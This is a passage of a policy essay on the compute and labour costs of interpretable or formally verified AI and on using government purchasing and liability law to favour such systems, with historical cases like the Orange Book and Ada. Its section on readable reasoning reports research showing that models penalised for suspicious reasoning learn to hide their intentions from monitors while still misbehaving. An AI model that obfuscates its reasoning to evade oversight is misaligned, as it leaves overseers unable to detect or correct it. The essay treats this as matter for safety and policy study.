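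Needing more text is different from needing more chips, because a frontier developer that already trains on most of the good text it can find may be unable to get seven times as much at any price. The ParityTransformer is also only partly interpretable, because its attention is unrestricted. On one automated test of whether a language model can describe what features mean, it scored 0.796, while two tools that analyse an ordinary model after training scored 0.859 and 0.891. But it did better than such tools when researchers tried to change the model's answers by editing a few features.

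The largest model built around readable concepts is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*). Just before the model chooses its next words, an extra module rewrites its internal state as a sum of three parts: about 33,000 concepts with human-readable labels, such as "state elections" or "Mediterranean cuisine"; unlabelled concepts that the model found for itself; and a remainder. Because the final step only adds these parts up, each word's score splits exactly into contributions from each concept and the remainder. A user can also turn a concept up or down without retraining the model.

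Guide Labs trained small models with and without its interpretability module, over a thousandfold range of compute. The interpretable models performed slightly worse, but the gap, which Guide Labs calls a small, fixed offset, did not widen as the models grew. If that holds at the frontier, it would be the most encouraging result in the field for anyone who wants to reward interpretable designs.

The offset may well be fixed, but the paired models were too small to establish it. They were far smaller than Steerling-8B, and the curve fitted to them predicted a loss of 2.61 for the large model, which came out slightly worse at 2.72. The fitted curves also imply that, with unlimited compute, the interpretable models would reach a lower loss than their opaque counterparts (for the conventional type of language model, 1.193 against 1.857), which Guide Labs doesn't claim. Madsen and colleagues point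 out that the module makes up about 89% of a ten-million-parameter network, which handicaps the smallest interpretable models and makes their improvement look steeper than it is.

The other evidence is a comparison with other companies' models. According to Guide Labs' announcement of the report (2026), Steerling-8B averages 51.6 on seven standard tests. Six models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, average between 48.2 and 67.3. Guide Labs says its model is ahead of those trained with comparable amounts of compute. It is ahead of LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, which each used about twice as much, but LLaDA 8B also used about twice as much and scored 61.8. LLaDA is arguably the fairest comparison, because it and Steerling-8B both generate text by filling in blanks, whereas most language models write one token after another. Much of LLaDA's lead comes from mathematics,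 so different training data might explain it. None of the six models is close to the current frontier.

One outside group, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), examined how interpretable Steerling-8B is in *The Standard Interpretable Model*. Leaving out the unlabelled concepts, they found that the model's predictions depend on about 500 of its 33,000 labelled ones, still too many for a person to follow. Limiting the model to 16 concepts at a time made the explanations short enough to use but worsened its predictions, a penalty that Guide Labs had mostly avoided without that limit.

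Smaller experiments also find moderate costs. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, separate the information that attention updates from the information that the processing blocks update. At 29 million parameters, their most interpretable setting raised loss by 8% and their recommended one by 2.5%. These numbers sound small, but loss falls very slowly as compute grows. In Madsen and colleagues' ordinary models it fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.060. At that rate, making up for an 8% higher loss takes

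$$1.08^{1/0.060} \approx 3.6$$

times as much compute, and making up for 2.5% takes about 1.5 times as much. The exponent comes from different models and data, so this is only a rough conversion. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) measures the interpretability of single units on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Its sparse model scored 0.866 and an ordinary model with equal loss 0.605, but the sparse model had to be eight times as wide.

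The penalty seems to grow with the share of the computation that a design exposes. Steerling-8B shows which concepts went into the last step, but the large network that computes those concepts is as opaque as any other. The ParityTransformer shows what enters each processing block, and its penalty is about tenfold. The weight-sparse models expose every connection, and their penalty is at least a hundredfold. The comparison is loose because each group measured the penalty differently. Still, a rule that rewards "interpretable" models without specifying how much they must explain will probably attract designs like Steerling-8B, because they are the cheapest to build.

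### Readable reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can have people or another model read it for signs of trouble. This requires no new architecture. OpenAI says this reasoning can provide information about concerning behaviour, including deception, but that relying on it fully is a brittle strategy that may stop working.

Keeping a model's reasoning readable also involves trade-offs. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that penalising a model for suspicious-looking reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions while still misbehaving. They suggest that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" by giving up strong training pressure on the reasoning itself. Guan, Wang and colleagues, also at OpenAI, found in *Monitoring Monitorability*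 (2025) that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing overall. Neither paper gives a single multiple that can be compared with the penalties above.

Even readable reasoning may not show why a model gave its answer. Barbiero and colleagues tested whether the predictions of Qwen2.5, an older open model, depend on the same internal information as its written reasoning. On a scale from 0 (complete dependence) to 1 (no dependence), the scores were consistently above 0.8. The test covers only one family of models and uses a demanding mathematical definition of dependence, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that readable reasoning is useful in practice. It does suggest grouping readable reasoning with behavioural tests, which can equally be applied to opaque models, rather than with mechanistic explanations.

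### The dispute over accuracy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy a myth. Her claim was mainly about structured data (tables whose columns already have a clear meaning). She argued that simple models often do as well as complicated ones on such data once somebody has prepared the columns carefully.

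Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used to judge whether a defendant will be arrested again. A model of three short rules, based on age, sex and the number of previous offences, predicted new arrests about as accurately. Rudin also argued that such results are to be expected when many different models fit a set of data almost equally well, because at least one of those models is likely to be simple.

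Later comparisons mostly support her on tabular data. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven interpretable methods with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off. The tie on FICO's credit data fits this pattern. A bank or court that uses tabular data may therefore lose almost no performance by choosing an interpretable model. The main cost is the skilled work of preparing the data and searching for a good simple model.

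Language lacks ready-made columns, and Barbiero and colleagues explain why this matters. Suppose a model may use only a fixed list of concepts. If $Z$ is the full input, $C$ the concepts computed from it, $\hat{Y}$ the model's prediction and $Y$ the correct answer, then

$$I(Y;\hat{Y}) \leq I(Y;C) \leq I(Y;Z),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The concepts cannot reveal more about the answer than the input from which they come. If the list leaves out something relevant, the model loses that information for good. The prediction may lose more if the model can combine the concepts only in ways that are simple enough for people to follow.

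Their solution is to add an unrestricted component that supplies whatever the concepts miss. During training, this component receives the interpretable part's predictions but cannot change what that part learns. A user can therefore switch the component off later and have the same interpretable model that training without it would have produced. They report that language models built this way match equivalent opaque ones, and they conclude that the trade-off comes from how models are designed and is not inherent.

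This conclusion seems too strong. The complete system matches the opaque model, but it contains an opaque component, and the more that component contributes, the less the concepts explain. If a user switches the component off, the trade-off returns. The experiments also used the architecture of GPT-2, a model from 2019, so they provide little evidence about frontier models. The method does clearly separate the explained and unexplained parts of a prediction, and a regulator could use this to set a minimum for the explained part.

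### The cost of formal proof

The effort of proving software correct is measured mostly in labour, and the usual baseline is seL4, the operating system kernel that withstood professional attackers in the American military programme. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report that designing and writing its 8,700 lines of C code took about 2.2 person-years. Proving that the code met its specification took about 20 person-years, roughly nine times as much work. Nine of those 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and the team estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take about six person-years.

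At the original rate, one person proved about 435 lines of code a year. At the estimated later rate, one person would prove 1,450. A million-line program would then take nearly 700 person-years if the work grew in proportion to length, and in practice it grew faster. This is why, before AI could help, people mainly proved small, critical programs.

AI systems can now do some of the work of writing and proving verified programs. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, assembled 12,504 formal specifications and had off-the-shelf language models write programs with proofs that a checker would accept. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, whose automatic solver fills in many of the steps; 44% in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs; and 27% in Lean, where the model must write more of the proof. On the narrower task of proving existing Dafny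 programs correct, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Models have improved a good deal since, so these figures probably understate what they can do in late 2026.

A success rate of 27% is more useful here than it would be for ordinary code, because the checker rejects every faulty proof. A failed attempt wastes some computing time but doesn't put a hidden error into the product. A developer can try again, although a model that fails on a problem once will often fail on it repeatedly.

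However, the benchmark's programs are much shorter than an operating system core, and they came with specifications. In seL4, thousands of facts about different parts of the program had to fit together, and people first had to agree on what the program should do. We can't infer from success rates on separate short tasks how many of the 20 person-years AI would save. The cost is probably falling fastest for the mechanical part of the work, so specification and review are a growing share of the total. All of these costs are for verified artefacts. Nobody has proved useful properties of a frontier model itself, so there is no comparable figure for that.

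### Converting compute into time

A compute penalty can also be expressed as a delay. Suppose that the compute used to train frontier models grows 5-fold a year, and that better algorithms let developers get 3 times as much out of the same compute each year. These rates are close to estimates that the research group Epoch AI published in 2024. Together they make the effective compute behind the best opaque model grow 15-fold a year. A verifiable design with penalty $F$ reaches today's opaque level once effective compute has grown by a factor of $F$, so its lag $\tau$ in years satisfies

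$$15^{\tau} = F, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tau = \frac{\ln F}{\ln 15}.$$

For a hundredfold penalty this gives $\ln 100 / \ln 15 = 4.61/2.71$, or about 1.7 years.

| Design | Largest size tested | Compute penalty | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-Stream Transformer (Kerce and Fox) | 29 million parameters | 1.5–3.6, converted from loss | 2–6 months |
| ParityTransformer (Mack and colleagues) | 1.3 billion parameters | 8–14 | 9–12 months |
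| Weight-sparse transformers (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*) | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100–1,000 | 20–31 months |

Steerling-8B has no row because Guide Labs reports its offset as a change in fitted curves, which can't be converted into a single multiple. The lags in the table are surprisingly short because growth of 15-fold a year makes up for large penalties quickly. At 4-fold a year, a hundredfold penalty would mean a lag of 3.3 years.

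A developer can avoid waiting by spending more. If an opaque model cost $100 million to train, an equally capable verifiable one would cost $10 billion at a hundredfold penalty. If the penalty also applies in use, each answer would cost a hundred times as much too. The revenue lost by waiting instead has to be calculated separately.

Most of the formula's assumptions favour the verifiable design. For example, it assumes that the developer of the verifiable design has the same budget as the makers of opaque models. With a tenth of that budget, the lag grows by another ten months.

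It also assumes that every improvement in algorithms helps both kinds of model equally. Some may not, such as software that speeds up the multiplication of solid blocks of numbers. If the verifiable design got more compute each year but no benefit at all from better algorithms, its penalty would triple annually. The lag after $t$ years would then be

$$\tau(t) = \frac{\ln 100 + t \ln 3}{\ln 15},$$

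which starts at 1.7 years and reaches 3.3 after four.

The formula's most important assumption is that the design keeps scaling. The penalties in the table come from small models, and developers would have to extrapolate them to models thousands of times larger. If a design stops improving or stops being interpretable at some size, it will never reach today's frontier, and its lag will grow by a year every year, so 1.7 years is a lower bound. OpenAI's researchers hope to bring weight-sparse models to the level of GPT-3. If they finished one in October 2026, it would match an opaque model more than six years old.

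## Using government purchasing

If a verifiable AI system costs more than its opaque rivals or reaches the market a year or two later, its developer needs a customer who will accept the higher price or the delay. A government can be that customer without passing a law that binds anyone else, because it only has to change how its own agencies compare bids.

### How a preference works

An agency that wants to buy software publishes a solicitation, which describes the job and explains how staff will judge the bids. Suppose an agency wants a system to sort disability claims for five years. One vendor offers an opaque frontier model for $10 million, and another offers an interpretable system for $13 million. If staff judge the bids on price alone, the agency will choose the opaque model.

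The bluntest way to favor verifiable AI through purchasing is a *minimum requirement*, which excludes every bid that lacks a stated property. An agency buying a system to decide claims might require that an auditor be able to recompute each refusal from named facts in the claimant's file. This would rule out an opaque model however low its price, because an auditor can't recompute a refusal from an explanation that the model writes afterwards. The danger is that too few vendors qualify. A single qualified vendor can charge a high price, and if none qualifies, the agency has to drop the requirement or go without a system.

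The agency could instead award points. Say it offers 50 for performance, 30 for price and 20 for interpretability. The opaque model gets 48, 30 and 4, for a total of 82. The interpretable system gets 42, 23 and 18, and wins with 83. If the agency had offered only 10 points for interpretability and halved both systems' interpretability scores, the opaque model would have won by 80 to 74.

A *price adjustment* expresses the preference in money. The agency adds to each bid the loss it expects from failures that nobody can explain, and then picks the lowest total. Write $B$ for a bid and $L$ for the expected loss, with $v$ for the interpretable system and $o$ for the opaque one. The interpretable system wins if

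$$B_v < B_o + L_o - L_v.$$

Suppose an agency can buy an opaque system for $10 million or an interpretable one for $13 million, and each has a 5% chance of developing a fault that makes it refuse valid claims. With the opaque system, staff take a year to find the pattern, and the appeals, repeat reviews and compensation cost $80 million. With the interpretable system, staff trace the fault within weeks, and the same expenses come to $16 million. The expected losses are $4 million and $0.8 million, so the interpretable system has the lower expected total cost at any price below $13.2 million. At $13 million, the agency pays $3 million more to reduce its expected loss by $3.2 million.

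A small change in the estimated chance of a fault could reverse this result. If the chance is 4%, the limit falls to $12.56 million and the opaque model wins. No agency can estimate such a chance to within one percentage point, so the official who chooses the figure may well decide who wins the contract. Publishing the adjustment before any bids arrive would at least stop officials from choosing it to favour a particular bidder.

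A large compute penalty would outweigh any plausible adjustment. If $1 million of the opaque bid pays for computing, the interpretable vendor would need $100 million for the same work at the hundredfold penalty of the weight-sparse models, and its bid would be about $109 million. The difference in losses would be only $64 million even if the fault were certain to occur.

If nobody has an interpretable system to sell yet, the agency can make an *advance market commitment*. Suppose it promises $50 million for the first claims system that can read handwritten medical records and pass a stated test of interpretability. A developer expects to spend $15 million on research and, if that succeeds, another $10 million on delivery. Success would leave $40 million after delivery costs, so the research is worth funding if its chance of success is above 15/40, or 37.5%.

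Writing the specification is the difficult part because the agency has to do it years before the product exists. If the agency sets the required performance at today's level, it may have to buy something obsolete. If it asks for performance close to that of the best opaque model on the day of delivery, the developer can't know in advance how good the product has to be. The promised payment would also have to cover the full training bill and compensate the developer for the risk of failure, which becomes a large sum if a verifiable general-purpose model takes a hundred times as much compute to train as an opaque one.

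A promise to be *first buyer* requires less of the developer than an advance market commitment does. The agency agrees to take early versions of a product while they are still expensive or awkward to use. The developer gets revenue, reports of what goes wrong, and a customer it can cite when selling to others. The agency takes on more of the risk, because it pays for the early versions even if no good product follows.

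### The Federation of American Scientists' proposal

A 2025 memo from the Federation of American Scientists proposes that agencies count a lack of understanding as a cost when buying highly advanced AI for high-stakes work and national security. This amounts to a price adjustment, but the memo gives no formula or figures.

The memo discusses three vulnerabilities that could go into the calculation. A model may reason from outdated facts after an alliance shifts or a government falls. It may leak secrets memorised during training, and users may find prompts that get around its safety rules. Interpretability research might help with all three, for example by showing engineers how a model stores an outdated fact so that they can correct it without damaging the rest of the model. But these benefits are still only hoped for, and an interpretable model can also leak secrets. To justify an adjustment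 like the $3.2 million above, an agency would need evidence that the specific system on offer fails less often or costs less to fix.

It would also need a ranking of interpretability, which is hard to define, according to the memo. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology could develop standard measures, but says this may be premature.

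The memo is also unclear about whether the ranking would cover systems or companies, since it discusses how interpretable different systems are but elsewhere proposes to rank companies' "interpretability efforts". A company may employ excellent interpretability researchers and still sell an opaque model, so a ranking of efforts could favor the opaque systems it was meant to disadvantage. An agency that wants to change which designs win contracts should rank the systems, for example by the share of each prediction that comes from the explained part of the model.

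The memo lists advance market commitments and first-buyer promises among ways to fund research, but doesn't work out how either would operate. It suggests first-buyer promises for "interpretability platforms", which are tools for examining models, including opaque ones.

### What American agencies ask of vendors

In July 2025, President Trump ordered that the language models federal agencies buy follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must not manipulate their answers in favour of ideological dogmas. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) explains how agencies should apply the order. Russell Vought, who directs the Office of Management and Budget, sent it to agencies in December 2025 as memorandum M-26-04. His office issues purchasing guidance across the government.

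Under M-26-04, an agency must request four things from anyone selling it a language model:

- an acceptable use policy
- summary "cards" that describe the model, the system or the data, including how the developer trained the model, what risks it found and how the model scored on tests
- tutorials or guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

If the planned use calls for it, the agency may also ask about the model's standing instructions, its content filters, the vendor's own tests for bias, and any training done outside the United States. It may also ask for product features, such as one that makes the model cite its sources. But Vought advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as a model's weights.

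The two principles describe a model's answers, but the evidence is mostly documents supplied by the vendor. None of the required items shows how the model produces an answer. A feature that cites sources comes closest, but although users can check a claim against the cited source, the model may have reached the claim in some other way. An interpretable model and an opaque one with equally good documentation would both satisfy the memorandum.

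The memorandum's enforcement provisions are stronger than its requirements for evidence. Under the memorandum, agencies should make the relevant requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. A rule on interpretability could use the same clause. Writing in Lawfare, Hickok (2026) objects that the memorandum allows vendors to evaluate themselves and provides only weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to amend those contracts only "to the extent practicable", though they should do so before extending them.

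A footnote in Vought's memorandum lets agencies use vendors' disclosures more broadly when comparing offers, provided the solicitation lists the relevant factors. An agency could presumably use this provision to give preference to interpretable systems, if it knew how to score interpretability. The memorandum encourages agencies to follow it for national security systems but does not require them to, so its requirements leave out much of the work for which the Federation most wants a preference. It also expires after two years unless the Office of Management and Budget renews it.

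Individual departments have since incorporated the memorandum into their own purchasing. A May 2026 letter from the Department of Energy (2026) describes truth-seeking and ideological neutrality as principles that agencies must enforce when they buy language models.

### The Orange Book

The United States has tried to buy verified systems before. In the late 1960s, its military began to let people with and without clearance to see secrets use the same computers at the same time. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) traces what followed. Government advisers reported in 1970 that no existing technology could reliably keep secrets from uncleared users of a shared machine. In 1972, an Air Force panel proposed what became known as a security kernel, a core program that checks every request for information, protects itself from tampering and is small enough for people to analyse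 completely. The panel estimated that doing without secure systems cost $100 million a year.

At first the government paid for such systems itself. The Air Force's main project ended in 1976 when its funding collapsed, partly because some senior officials believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving. Steve Walker, an official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, then promoted a different strategy, in which the government would publish criteria, computer makers would build products to meet them, and a new centre at the National Security Agency would evaluate the products. The criteria appeared in August 1983 in a volume known as the Orange Book.

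The book sorted systems into classes. The figures below show how many evaluations were completed in each class except D, the lowest, which was for systems with minimal protection.

| Class | What it added | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users decide who may read their files | 1 |
| C2 | Records of who did what, and no traces of deleted data in new files | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels that users cannot override | 28 |
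| B2 | A formal model of the security rules | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design follows the model | 5 |
| A1 | Formal verification of the design | 4 |

Some products went through evaluation more than once, so at most four products reached A1 in 15 years. Even A1 required proof only of the design. Drafts of the book had included a class A2, for systems whose program code was also verified, but the final version reduced it to a speculative section.

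The evaluators had expected vendors to enter at C2 and work their way up. They called B1 "training wheels" for the real work at B2 and above. But vendors soon found the criteria harder to meet than they had thought. IBM's security product RACF, which a draft had used as an example of C2, received only C1, apparently because it did not guarantee that new files were free of deleted data. IBM's engineers thought this safeguard would slow the system too much. A competing product had the safeguard and passed.

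Vendors and evaluators also disagreed about what the criteria's wording meant. For example, the criteria required controls on "named objects", and it was disputed whether these included the channels through which programs exchange messages. An online forum for such questions collected more than 2,500 entries. One entry from 1988 defines "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also began to demand detailed design documents for C2 and B1 systems, though the criteria had barely required them, so vendors hired people to write documents that their own engineers did not use.

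Digital Equipment, then a major computer maker, conceived an A1 kernel for its VAX machines in 1981. A prototype was running by 1984, but full testing by customers began only in late 1989. By then the computer it ran on was slow and expensive compared with newer VAX models. The kernel did not support Ethernet, the usual way of connecting office computers. Digital had also designed it for many people sharing one machine, but customers were moving to individual workstations. Export controls would probably have blocked many sales abroad, even to close NATO allies.

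Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990. Lipner, who managed the group responsible and made the decision, says the market was too small, though some of his colleagues thought there were enough buyers. Honeywell's experience supports Lipner. Its SCOMP, the first system to reach A1, sold fewer than 30 copies in its original version and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would add at most about 5% to the market for a B3 system, and Honeywell settled for B3.

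In 1987 the government adopted a less demanding policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", which required agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems. It worked in that most vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, and government customers could buy little else. The number of completed evaluations peaked at 17 in 1994. But vendors could now satisfy their government customers without producing a formal proof.

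Lipner gives two main reasons why the higher classes failed. The government was too small a market to change how vendors built their products, and neither commercial nor government customers valued the changes the book required. The secrecy rules were a particular problem because, to prevent leaks, they barred a program that had handled secret information from writing anything a less trusted user might read. The Naval Research Laboratory found a system built on such rules almost unusable for military email. Exceptions made it usable but weakened the mathematical argument for its security.

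He judges that, overall, the harm outweighed the good. He grants that the features of C2 are now common, but leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway. After an international scheme replaced the Orange Book, security researchers showed that evaluated products survived attacks no better than others. In 2014, the American part of that scheme stated that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost. This is good evidence against document-heavy evaluation, but much weaker evidence about formal proof, which few of the evaluated products had.

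### The Ada mandate

The Orange Book was written in the hope that demand would follow once secure products existed. By contrast, the Pentagon required the programming language Ada, which it had created in the 1970s, for new software from 1987, as the National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997) recounts. Although writing a program in Ada doesn't prove anything about it, the mandate is a useful precedent for verifiable architectures because it rewarded a way of building software and did not just set a standard for the finished product.

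The Pentagon's policy led to many conflicts and "has not been implemented evenly", according to an announcement in Software Engineering News of the Council's study. Commercial software had meanwhile grown rapidly, mostly without Ada.

Projects could ask for a waiver from the Ada mandate. Easy exemptions weaken any mandate beyond the projects they release, because toolmakers must recover their spending from fewer customers. Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm spends $60 million developing Ada tools and expects 1,000 projects to need them. It has to recover $60,000 from each. If 400 projects get waivers, it has to recover $100,000 from each of the other 600. Those projects then have a stronger case that Ada is too expensive, so some of them will get waivers too. A firm that expects this may not develop the tools at all. The uneven use of Ada could also have come from managers who ignored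 the rule.

The mandate itself may also have hurt Ada. Keller, writing in the trade press, quoted an executive at the software company Rational who expected the language to benefit from the end of the mandate. The executive thought many engineers were hostile to Ada because the Pentagon had imposed it.

In November 1996, the National Research Council recommended narrowing the Ada requirement to weapons systems and other warfighting software, according to Nextgov's *Report suggests DOD limit Ada use* (1996). The Council explained that military software often has to meet demands for reliability and safety that popular commercial programs do not. According to Keller, it also wanted the Pentagon to spend $15 million a year on keeping Ada current. The mandate ended in 1997, after the Department of Defense gave the military services its response to the study in *Use of the Ada Programming Language*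 (1997).

The narrower rule would have required Ada only where failures were most serious and funded its upkeep directly. That seems more sensible than requiring Ada everywhere and then granting exceptions, but it would have meant giving up on changing how the rest of the industry wrote software.

### Why buyers chose unverified products

Ignorance of the danger was only a small part of the explanation. In the 1970s, teams of experts broke into nearly every operating system they tried. Schafer, in *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*, recalls that one company sold such break-ins as a service, hoping that alarmed clients would pay for a thorough redesign. Some clients refused to believe the results until they watched a remote user take over their system. Others decided that no real attacker would go to so much trouble. Most wanted the particular holes fixed quickly, and these fixes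 tended to create new holes.

The clients' choice was partly reasonable, because none of them could have afforded a redesign alone and most of the benefit would have gone to other users of the same operating system. Vendors could have spread the cost over all their customers, but too few customers were asking for a redesign. In theory, a government purchasing preference is a good solution because it combines the demand of many buyers.

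In practice, agencies published solicitations that implied strict security requirements, then waived or weakened them. Officials could see that verified products cost more, did less and ran on older hardware. The benefit was protection against a break-in that might never come, or might come only after the official had moved to another job. Since few agencies bought verified products, vendors had to spread their costs over few sales, which kept prices high.

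The military kept buying operating systems that its own experts could break into, because those systems worked on most days. This casts doubt on a warning cited in the Federation's memo. The National Security Commission on AI, a body set up by Congress, warned that leaders and operators will not use AI systems that prove unreliable or unpredictable. If the warning were right, interpretable systems would have a ready market in high-stakes work.

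### How far the comparison holds for AI

Interpretable AI has better prospects than A1 did in one respect, which is demand outside the military. Few civilian companies needed secrecy labels, but banks have to give reasons for refusing loans, and courts and benefits offices have similar needs. A vendor could sell the same interpretable system to public and private customers and spread its costs over both. A minimum requirement could work now for decisions based on tables of data, where the agency would give up little accuracy and several vendors could qualify.

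Formal proof of software is also becoming cheaper. Digital had to rely on scarce specialists and slow tools, but language models now write many short proofs on their own. An agency that wants a firewall or login system with proven properties can list those properties in the solicitation and let vendors choose how to prove them. Larger software may still need an advance market commitment, and the developer of an opaque model may win the contract.

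The problem is much worse for general-purpose models. Digital could build a working A1 kernel, but no developer has an interpretable model close to the frontier. Slow evaluation is also a bigger problem than it was in the 1980s. Another A1 product, a set of network devices called Blacker, spent five years in evaluation. If the effective compute behind opaque models grows 15-fold a year, a verifiable model that matches the best of them when its evaluation begins will be about fourfold behind after six months, 15-fold behind after one year and 225-fold behind after two. A purchasing rule would have to let evaluators check changes to an approved design quickly, without starting again for every version.

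The criteria would also be harder to write than the Orange Book's. The Orange Book was based on a mathematical model of security, and vendors still argued with evaluators for years about what counted as an object. Nobody has a comparable model of what it means to understand an AI system. If an agency started scoring interpretability today, it would probably end up scoring explanations and documents, because every vendor can supply those.

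M-26-04 may already play a similar role to C2. Developers of language models typically write acceptable use policies anyway, and many publish cards, so most vendors can comply without changing their models. A low requirement like this can raise the general standard, but it won't lead vendors to the top class unless that class earns them something the lower ones don't, such as a reserved share of contracts or a guaranteed volume of purchases.

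Agencies would also need to pay for exemptions. An agency that insists on an opaque model could pay the price adjustment from its own budget into a fund for buying verifiable systems. In the disability claims example, it would pay $10 million for the opaque model and $3.2 million for the exemption. The official who chose the model would have to find the extra money that year, whether or not the system ever failed.

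## Using liability and insurance

Liability law decides who pays when a product injures somebody, so it affects every sale in a jurisdiction, whereas a purchasing preference affects only what the government buys. For example, an AI controller may set the doses in an insulin pump. If the pump gives too much insulin, the patient may collapse, spend weeks in hospital and sue the developer.

Under California's general rule, the patient would have to show that the developer failed to take ordinary care, which is much harder if nobody can tell why the controller chose the dose. An expert witness can point to a mistake in a readable formula but may be unable to find one in a neural network. Existing law may therefore reward opacity, since the maker of an opaque pump can escape claims it would lose if the pump were readable.

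Legislators can change this in three ways. A *safe harbour* protects developers whose systems have a certificate, so it favours verifiable systems if the certificate requires verifiability. A *shift in the burden of proof* makes the developer show that an unexplainable system was not at fault. *Strict liability* makes every developer pay for the harm its system causes, even if the developer was careful, and so rewards any design that causes less harm.

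### Ball's exchange of certificates for protection

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House on AI, set out the best-known safe harbour in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under his proposal, a government commission would license private bodies to write safety and security standards and audit developers against them. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that earned a certificate would be protected from lawsuits over harm other people caused by misusing their models.

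Ball argues for this by pointing to the weaknesses of lawsuits and agencies. Courts decide what counted as reasonable care only after an accident, and courts in different states may disagree, so a developer can't know in advance what it has to do. An agency could write rules beforehand, but might take years to update them. Private bodies could revise their standards as quickly as the models change, and would compete with each other for developers.

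One objection is that certifiers would compete by being lenient. Ball answers that the commission could withdraw the licence of a certifier that ignored violations. Its developers would then need a new certificate to keep their protection, which gives them some reason to avoid a certifier with a bad reputation. The protection would also not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

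Whether this is enough depends on how well the commission can oversee the certifiers. The proposal uses private bodies because government lacks expertise, but overseeing them takes much of that same expertise. The proposal also doesn't specify what the standards should require. A private body that required interpretable models would have few customers among frontier developers, while a competitor that required only tests and good records could certify them all.

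### California's SB 813

California has tried a similar exchange, but lawmakers removed most of the reward before it became law. Senator Jerry McNerney wrote the bill, SB 813, and Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become one of the certifiers, sponsored it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version, under which the Attorney General would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Certification would be a complete defence to lawsuits over injuries or property damage caused by the certified system, unless the plaintiff alleged intentional misconduct.

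This went further than Ball's proposal. It covered the system's own failures as well as misuse, made no exception for gross negligence, and also protected businesses that used the system. The committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover anything from the company or the developer. The committee thought the rule would even encourage companies not to look for dangers, because their misconduct would not count as intentional if they did not know about the dangers.

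The Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the immunity as unnecessary, because a developer that met a meaningful standard could already use that fact to show a court that it had been careful. The group also argued that victims should not lose their rights because of a poor standard. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity asked McNerney to remove the immunity. Business groups objected to other parts of the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were undefined, and TechNet, a trade association, wanted the state to rely on established standards bodies.

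A group of academics and civil society experts replied that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies, and that independent experts could write strong standards while answering to government. That is a good argument for private certifiers, but not for letting a certificate cancel a victim's claim.

McNerney agreed to amendments in response to the concerns in the committee's analysis. In the May 2025 version, a certificate gave a developer only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a court would assume that the developer had been careful unless admissible evidence showed otherwise. The protection no longer extended to companies that merely used the system.

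This was a large reduction. A person who sues for negligence already has to offer evidence of carelessness, so a presumption that such evidence can rebut may change few verdicts. The Appropriations Committee did not expect it to reduce litigation. It warned that the presumption might encourage more claims and make trials more complex, which would cost the courts about $10,500 for each eight-hour day. The committee held the bill in committee later that month.

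McNerney revived the bill in January 2026, adding a new state commission and renaming the certifiers "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). The bill summary in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) no longer lists the presumption and gives no reason for its removal. The change gave the consumer groups most of what they had asked for. TechNet complained that the revised bill "lacks clear incentives".

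A weaker legal benefit returned in July. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes an amendment that would make an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. The committee attributed the amendment to feedback from unnamed stakeholders. Further amendments in August removed the commission and its planned safety standards. The Chamber of Commerce had objected to the commission, arguing that no seven people could have the expertise to judge AI in every industry.

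Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), keeps the clause on lawsuits and states that nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or use AI in California. Both the reward and what the certifiers were supposed to examine had changed.

| Version | Legal benefit for the developer | What the certifier or auditor would examine |
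|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Immunity, except for intentional misconduct | The developer's care and its compliance with best practices |
| May 2025 | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | The same, with certificates for specific models and applications |
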